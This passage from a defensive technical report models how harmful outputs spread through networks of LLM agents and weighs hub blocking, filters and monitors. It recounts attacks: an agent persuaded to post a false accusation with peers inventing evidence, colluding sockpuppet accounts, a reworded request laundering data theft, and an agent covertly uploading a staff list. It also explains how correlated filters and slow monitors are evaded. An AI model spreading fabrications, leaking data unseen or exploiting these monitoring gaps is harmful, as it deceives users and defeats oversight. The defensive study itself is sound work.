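The forum attack centred more visibly on one agent. The attacker persuaded it to post a false accusation against another agent, and the post drew 299 comments from 42 agents. The posting agent wrote 108 of them (36%). Silencing it would still have left 191 comments by 41 other agents, some of which had invented supporting evidence. The platform restricted access to some tools for agents with low reputation scores, but this defence could have blocked the wrong agent, because one that objected to the accusations received more downvotes than upvotes.

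Two further attacks show why a map of accounts and messages may mislead an operator. In one, the attacker controlled three accounts that vouched for each other, so a victim that checked with several accounts was still relying on one source. In the other, the attacker asked an intermediary to collect personal information from a second agent. The intermediary reworded the request, and the message it sent to the second agent contained no trace of the attacker. An operator with a complete log could trace the exchange from agent to agent, but a filter looking for copied text would probably miss it.

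Microsoft Research also reports that a small fraction of the agents adopted security-related behaviours that limited how far attacks spread. In the test with three accounts, for example, some agents refused to treat agreement among their peers as proof. This is evidence from live agents that a few resistant agents can help protect others. Nobody chose which agents adopted these behaviours, so the benefit may have depended on where those agents happened to be in the network. An experimenter could test this by giving the same behaviours first to randomly chosen agents and then to the best-connected ones, and repeating the attacks each time.

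## Which epidemic results carry over to relayed outputs

OpenAI's agents built a new message board soon after losing the old one, and the agents on Microsoft's platform picked their own recipients from a directory. Standard epidemic models instead assume that the network stays the same during an outbreak. Predictions about blocking hubs rest on this and several similar assumptions. Operators can correct for some of these when they fail, but when others fail, it hardly matters which nodes operators block.

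### A known and fixed network

This assumption often fails for agents, mainly because they share stores. If 50 agents can all read and write one file, the file adds only 100 directed edges to the network but gives every agent a route to the other 49. Let w be the chance that an affected agent writes the harmful output to the file, and q the chance that a given reader then adopts it. If n agents share the file, each affected agent spreads the output through it to an average of wq(n − 1) others. With w = 0.3, q = 0.1 and n = 50, R is 1.47, so the outbreak grows.

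The operator can lower R with less disruption than removing the file would cause. Splitting the 50 agents evenly between two files lowers R to 0.72. Keeping one file but letting only ten agents write to it lowers R to 0.27, because the other 40 can adopt the output but can't pass it on through the file.

Removing the file closes this route until the agents find another store, which becomes the new hub. If the operator takes three days to find each new store and the agents take one day to set up the next, the agents have a working hub three-quarters of the time. A map drawn in advance won't include these later stores.

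Smaller errors in the map may matter little. Melchionna, Caloca and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Imperfect Information on Network Attack*, deleted real links and added false ones to maps of simulated networks with 2,500 nodes, then used the faulty maps to choose which nodes to remove from the networks. In networks with hubs, a map could lack 75% of the real links, and contain as many false links as there were real ones, with little effect on the results until the largest connected group had shrunk by half. Hubs still stand out on such a map because a hub with 100 links that loses 75% of them at random keeps about 25, while an ordinary agent with four keeps about one. In networks without hubs, missing links did more damage than false ones, so an operator of such a network should include suspected links on the map.

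Melchionna and colleagues gave every link the same chance of being missing. Omitting the shared file from the map is a different kind of error, because it removes all 100 of the file's links at once, so the file never appears in the ranking of nodes to block.

Agents may also keep changing partners. Passaro and colleagues compared their fixed networks with versions that reshuffled every connection before each interaction but kept each agent's degree. For one pair of words, sparse networks reached a consensus that a fully mixed population did not, but only when agents met the same neighbours repeatedly. Removing high-degree agents can still work under reshuffling because a hub keeps its many connections, but a dominating set fails because its members cover only the neighbours they had when the operator mapped the network.

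### Connections that run one way

When relays are one-way, each node counts in proportion to its in-degree j multiplied by its out-degree k. Schwartz, Cohen and colleagues, in *Percolation in Directed Scale-Free Networks*, derive the corresponding threshold for random networks. In terms of the reproduction number,

R = T⟨jk⟩/⟨k⟩.

The product is large when the same nodes have many connections in both directions. On the University of Notre Dame's website, pages had an average of about 4.6 links each way. Schwartz and colleagues measured an average product of about 200, compared with the 21 or so expected if the two numbers were unrelated. For the same transmission probability, that makes R more than nine times as high. *Epidemic thresholds in directed complex networks* (2011) finds that the threshold approaches zero in very unequal networks as the correlation between in-degree and out-degree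 rises.

A network with hubs can therefore be fairly safe if no hub both reads and writes a lot. In a directed version of the earlier network of 1,000 agents, with T = 0.2, R is about 4.7 if ten hubs have 100 connections in each direction and everyone else has four. Dividing the hubs' work between ten broadcasters, which write to 100 agents and read from four, and ten collectors, which do the reverse, keeps the total number of connections the same but lowers R to about 0.95, so outbreaks die out without any blocking.

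Blocking either all the broadcasters or all the collectors would lower R further, to about 0.79. The choice between them depends on what the operator wants to prevent. *Modeling Control Strategies of Respiratory Pathogens* explains that a person's incoming connections affect how likely they are to be infected, and their outgoing connections affect how likely they are to start an epidemic. A compromised broadcaster directly affects an average of 20 agents, compared with 0.8 for a collector. A collector has 100 sources, so an outbreak elsewhere is much more likely to reach it, which matters if it holds sensitive data.

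In a network with several kinds of hub, the operator can rank nodes by in-degree multiplied by out-degree. A coordinator with 30 incoming and 30 outgoing connections scores 900, and a broadcaster with four incoming and 100 outgoing scores 400. Blocking the coordinator lowers R more than twice as much as blocking the broadcaster, although ranking by out-degree or total degree would put the broadcaster first.

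Published comparisons of in-degree with out-degree don't agree. Shi, Jia and colleagues (2018), in *Two novel immunization strategies for epidemic control in directed scale-free networks*, claim to prove that nodes with high out-degrees are the better targets. However, their proof favours the quantity their equations use for incoming connections, so the result is unreliable. In the directed simulations of Melchionna and colleagues, ranking nodes by in-degree and by out-degree gave similar results. *Optimal dismantling of directed networks* (2025) proposes a measure designed to break up the largest group of nodes that can all reach one another, and reports that it outperformed existing methods on 15 real networks.

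All of these rankings treat connections as equally infectious, although agents may obey a coordinator far more readily than a peer. *Epidemic Percolation Networks, Epidemic Outcomes, and Interventions* avoids this assumption for human diseases by simulating which contacts would transmit infection and ranking people by those contacts alone. An operator who had measured how often agents adopt outputs from different senders could rank agents the same way.

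### More connections, more exposure

The formula for R also assumes that a hub with 100 neighbours exposes each of them as much as an ordinary agent exposes each of its four. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) compares this with a fixed budget, where each affected agent divides the same total exposure among all its recipients. The paper proves that R is then the same in every network if all agents are equally susceptible and each has at least one recipient. A hub that can send only five messages causes no more direct infections than any other agent that sends five.

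Blocking hubs lowers R much less under a fixed budget. In the undirected network of 1,000 agents, about a fifth of an ordinary agent's messages go to hubs. Blocking all ten hubs therefore lowers R by about 20%, compared with 89% under the standard assumption. If the senders redirect those messages to other agents, R doesn't fall.

The right assumption depends on the channel. One post on a shared board reaches every reader without extra steps, so the standard formula fits. The assumption of a fixed budget is a better fit for an agent that writes to each colleague separately and can take only a limited number of steps. So choosing nodes by degree should work better for boards, files and group messages than for private messages.

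Niu and colleagues also ran a small test of the standard assumption with six copies of the model grok-4.3. They planted one false report and gave each agent a reliability rating for every source. As the number of neighbours per agent rose from two to five, the average number of neighbours that adopted the report directly from the seed rose from 0.67 to 1.67. In every network, a third of the exposed neighbours adopted it. The model followed the ratings in all 420 decisions, so the test confirms how exposure adds up but doesn't show how readily agents believe an unrated claim.

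### Filters that miss some copies

A removed agent passes nothing on, but a filtered one might. Suppose that the operator of the undirected network keeps the ten hubs running, and a filter at each hub stops a share e of the harmful output that arrives. At T = 0.2,

R = 0.2[19.96(1 − e) + 2.40].

The first term in the brackets is the hubs' contribution and the second is the ordinary agents'. R falls below 1 only if e exceeds about 87%. A filter that stops 80% leaves R at about 1.3, so the outbreak can still grow.

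Filters only slightly above the threshold prevent large outbreaks but still allow considerable damage. An outbreak that starts at an ordinary agent affects an average of 6.4 agents with filters that stop 90% of harmful outputs, 3.0 with filters that stop 95%, and 2.2 with perfect filters. The threshold also rises steeply with the transmission probability T, from 95% at T = 0.3 to 99.5% at T = 0.4. Above about T = 0.42, even perfect filters at the hubs can't prevent large outbreaks.

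These percentages refer to everything one agent sends another during an outbreak, not to single messages. If a filter catches 87% of messages, checking each independently, and a sender tries five different wordings, the filter has only about a 50% chance of catching all five.

Existing filters may fall well short. In the customer-service experiments of Li and colleagues, filtering every channel prevented 34% of attacks. If the hubs' filters stopped the same share of harmful output, R would be about 3.1. The comparison is rough because Li and colleagues counted wrong final decisions rather than adoptions by individual agents.

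The operator could also check what leaves each hub. If the incoming and outgoing checks failed independently, each would need to stop only about 64%. But a filter that has missed a text once will often miss it again, unless the hub has rewritten it.

### Filters that fail together

The same problem arises across hubs because operators will often install one filter everywhere, and a text that gets past it at one hub may get past it at all ten. The table compares three ways filters can miss 10% of harmful texts on average. The outbreak sizes are estimates for a very large network with the same mix of agents.

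| How the filters fail | Texts with R above 1 | R for those texts | Share of agents that a large outbreak reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, on each message separately | None | Not applicable (0.88 for all texts) | No large outbreaks |
| Ten different filters, each always missing its own 10% of texts | 26% | Usually 1.3 | About 4% if two hubs are open |
| The same filter at every hub, always missing the same 10% | 10% | 4.5 | About 27% |

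If all ten hubs run the same filter, nine texts in ten are blocked at every hub, and the remaining one spreads as if the operator had blocked nothing. When they start from a random agent, about 27% of the texts that get through reach over a quarter of the network, so roughly one in 37 of all texts would spread that far. An attacker who can test texts against a copy of the filter would have better odds, and would need only one text that works.

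Using different filters helps, but less than the calculation with random failures suggests. An outbreak can grow once two of the ten hubs let the text through, and with ten separate filters this happens for about a quarter of texts. These outbreaks are much smaller because most of the hubs still stop the text.

He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, analyse a similar problem in groups of reviewers that vote on whether an agent may take a risky action. They count the fewest underlying faults that could together affect enough reviewers to approve the action. If three of five votes are enough and three reviewers read the same outdated data, that number is one. They prove that adding reviewers without requiring more votes never raises this number.

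The same count applies to filters. If all ten hubs use the same filter, a single fault opens all of them. If two suppliers each provide filters for five hubs, a single fault still opens five, and R is about 2.5. The outbreak needs two separate faults to grow only when no two hubs share a weakness.

He and Yu also simulated a panel of three reviewers, which approved an action if at least two of them did. When all three relied on one corrupted source, the panel approved unsafe actions 97.3% of the time. Labelling the reviewers as different models only lowered this to 96.8%, while giving them separate sources lowered it to 6.7%. The simulation used random draws instead of language models, so these figures follow from the chosen error rates. The 6.7% figure also doesn't account for faults in a model that the reviewers share.

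Filters from different companies may still share weaknesses. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose identical wrong answers more often than chance would predict. An operator can check for shared weaknesses by running candidate filters on the same harmful texts and counting how often they miss the same ones. A filter built on the same model as the agents is a particularly doubtful choice. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that a model that is unlikely to produce a certain vulnerability is also unlikely to detect or test for it.

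### Failures that need no contact

Epidemic models trace infections along network edges, but agents can fail together without exchanging anything. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that one malicious prompt or unusual case can cause every agent built on the same model to fail. The agents' agreement may then look like confirmation, although none influenced another.

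Software engineers encountered this problem long before language models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recounts an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested programs that different people had written independently from the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus later repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by five coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages, and again found many shared failures.

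Cutting connections doesn't prevent the initial failures. If a faulty update makes 5% of the 1,000 agents adopt a harmful plan, 50 agents are affected even if the operator has cut every connection. If the operator has blocked only the hubs, each of the 50 starts an outbreak that averages 2.2 agents, including itself, for a total of about 110. Blocking limits the additional spread, but the operator has to undo the update to stop new failures.

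An operator who mistakes a common cause for contagion may use the whole blocking budget on agents or links that aren't spreading the failure. Wu and colleagues say that studies of agent populations must distinguish transmission along an edge from independent failures and shared inputs. One test is to give the same task to isolated copies of the agents. If the copies fail at the same rate as the connected agents, contact isn't the cause. The same test could help explain how agents converged on the programmers' wiki.

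Sharing a model can also make contagion worse. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that agents with the same blind spots are less able to correct an error they receive, which raises the transmission probability. They also gain less from consulting each other. Niu and colleagues calculate that if every agent has a 65% chance of being right, and errors are independent, an agent needs 16 neighbours for a majority vote to be right 90% of the time. If all the agents fail on the same questions, the vote is right only 65% of the time, however many neighbours vote. In that case, connecting an agent to 16 neighbours increases its exposure to contagion without improving its accuracy.

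### Messages that change and corrections that fade

In standard epidemic models, the transmission probability T is fixed. But Papadopoulos and colleagues found that when agents retell a message, some versions are more infectious than the original. Suppose the operator has blocked the hubs at T = 0.2, and 1% of successful relays produce a version with T above 0.42, which the blocks can't contain. The average outbreak includes 1.2 relays before it dies out, so about one outbreak in 80 would produce such a version. The 1% is only an illustration, but preventing small outbreaks does more than protect the agents they would affect, because each relay could make the message more infectious.

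Agents can also lose a correction when their context is cleared, and Niu and colleagues include this in their equations. If clean agents check the claim and store a correction at a rate v, and lose corrections at a rate ω, the share of agents without one settles at

ω/(v + ω).

This share multiplies R. To bring an R of 4.5 below 1, the share must be less than about 22%, which means corrections must last at least about 3.5 times as long as the average wait for a check. If agents check once every ten hours, corrections must last at least 35 hours. A correction that disappears at the end of an eight-hour session would not last long enough, but one saved in the instruction file could.

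Shared memory can also undo a recovery. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) warns that rolling back an attack becomes much harder once memory and connections between agents are involved. The operator should remove the harmful text from the memory stores before restarting the agents, and check that no agent still running can write it back.

### A dominating set as a set of monitors

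Because network maps go out of date, filters miss some harmful outputs and messages change, an operator may prefer to detect outbreaks and respond to them. The operator can place monitors at a dominating set of agents, so that every agent is either a monitor or next to one. No published experiment with live agents appears to have used a dominating set for monitoring or blocking, so the following requirements come only from the models.

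Monitoring a dominating set keeps its members running, which matters because the set can be large. In the undirected network of 1,000 agents, about 40% of the ordinary agents have no hub among their neighbours. Covering them takes at least 80 agents besides the ten hubs, so a dominating set has at least about 90 members. Removing all of them would take out 9% of the network, when removing the ten hubs is already enough at T = 0.2. As monitors, the 90 can watch the agents that have no hub as a neighbour.

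In a directed network, the edges must point towards the monitors. If direction is ignored, the coordinator and the notes file each dominate the payroll team. The coordinator receives output from all the workers and from the file, so a monitor there can see every other node's output. A monitor at the file would miss the coordinator's instructions to the workers, because the coordinator never writes to the file.

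A monitor also has to be among the recipients. If each affected agent posts to all its neighbours, the monitor gets a copy at the first relay. If each agent instead sends to one of its four neighbours at random, and only one of the four is a monitor, the chance that no monitor has seen the message after five relays is about 24%. Having two monitors among every agent's neighbours would reduce this to 3%, which is a reason to use a coverage requirement of h = 2.

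Even a monitor that reads every message would miss an agent like worker 4, which uploaded the staff list and told nobody. To catch that, the operator also needs records of the agents' actions. Wu and colleagues suggest watching for repeated attempts at forbidden actions, unexpected writes to shared stores, and unsafe plans that persist after a correction. They also say the monitored agent should not control the logs or the power to intervene.

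The time available depends on how fast the output spreads. Suppose that monitors recognise a share d of affected agents, and that these agents have completed a share x of their relays by the time the operator cuts them off. The reproduction number becomes

R[1 − d(1 − x)].

With an R of 4.5 and perfect recognition, the operator must act before an affected agent has made about 22% of its relays. If the agent spreads its relays evenly over ten hours, the operator has a little over two hours. If monitors recognise only 90% of affected agents, the operator has about 80 minutes. Below 78% recognition, no response is fast enough.

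There is less time to respond at hubs, because a single post to a shared file can expose every reader at once. The operator would have to hold each hub message until the monitor has checked it. The monitor would then be acting as a filter, so the 87% requirement would apply again. For the other agents, the monitor can check messages after delivery. But if it wrongly flags 1% of sessions and the operator suspends every flagged agent, about ten of the 1,000 agents will be idle in each round even without an outbreak, as many as if the operator had blocked all the hubs.
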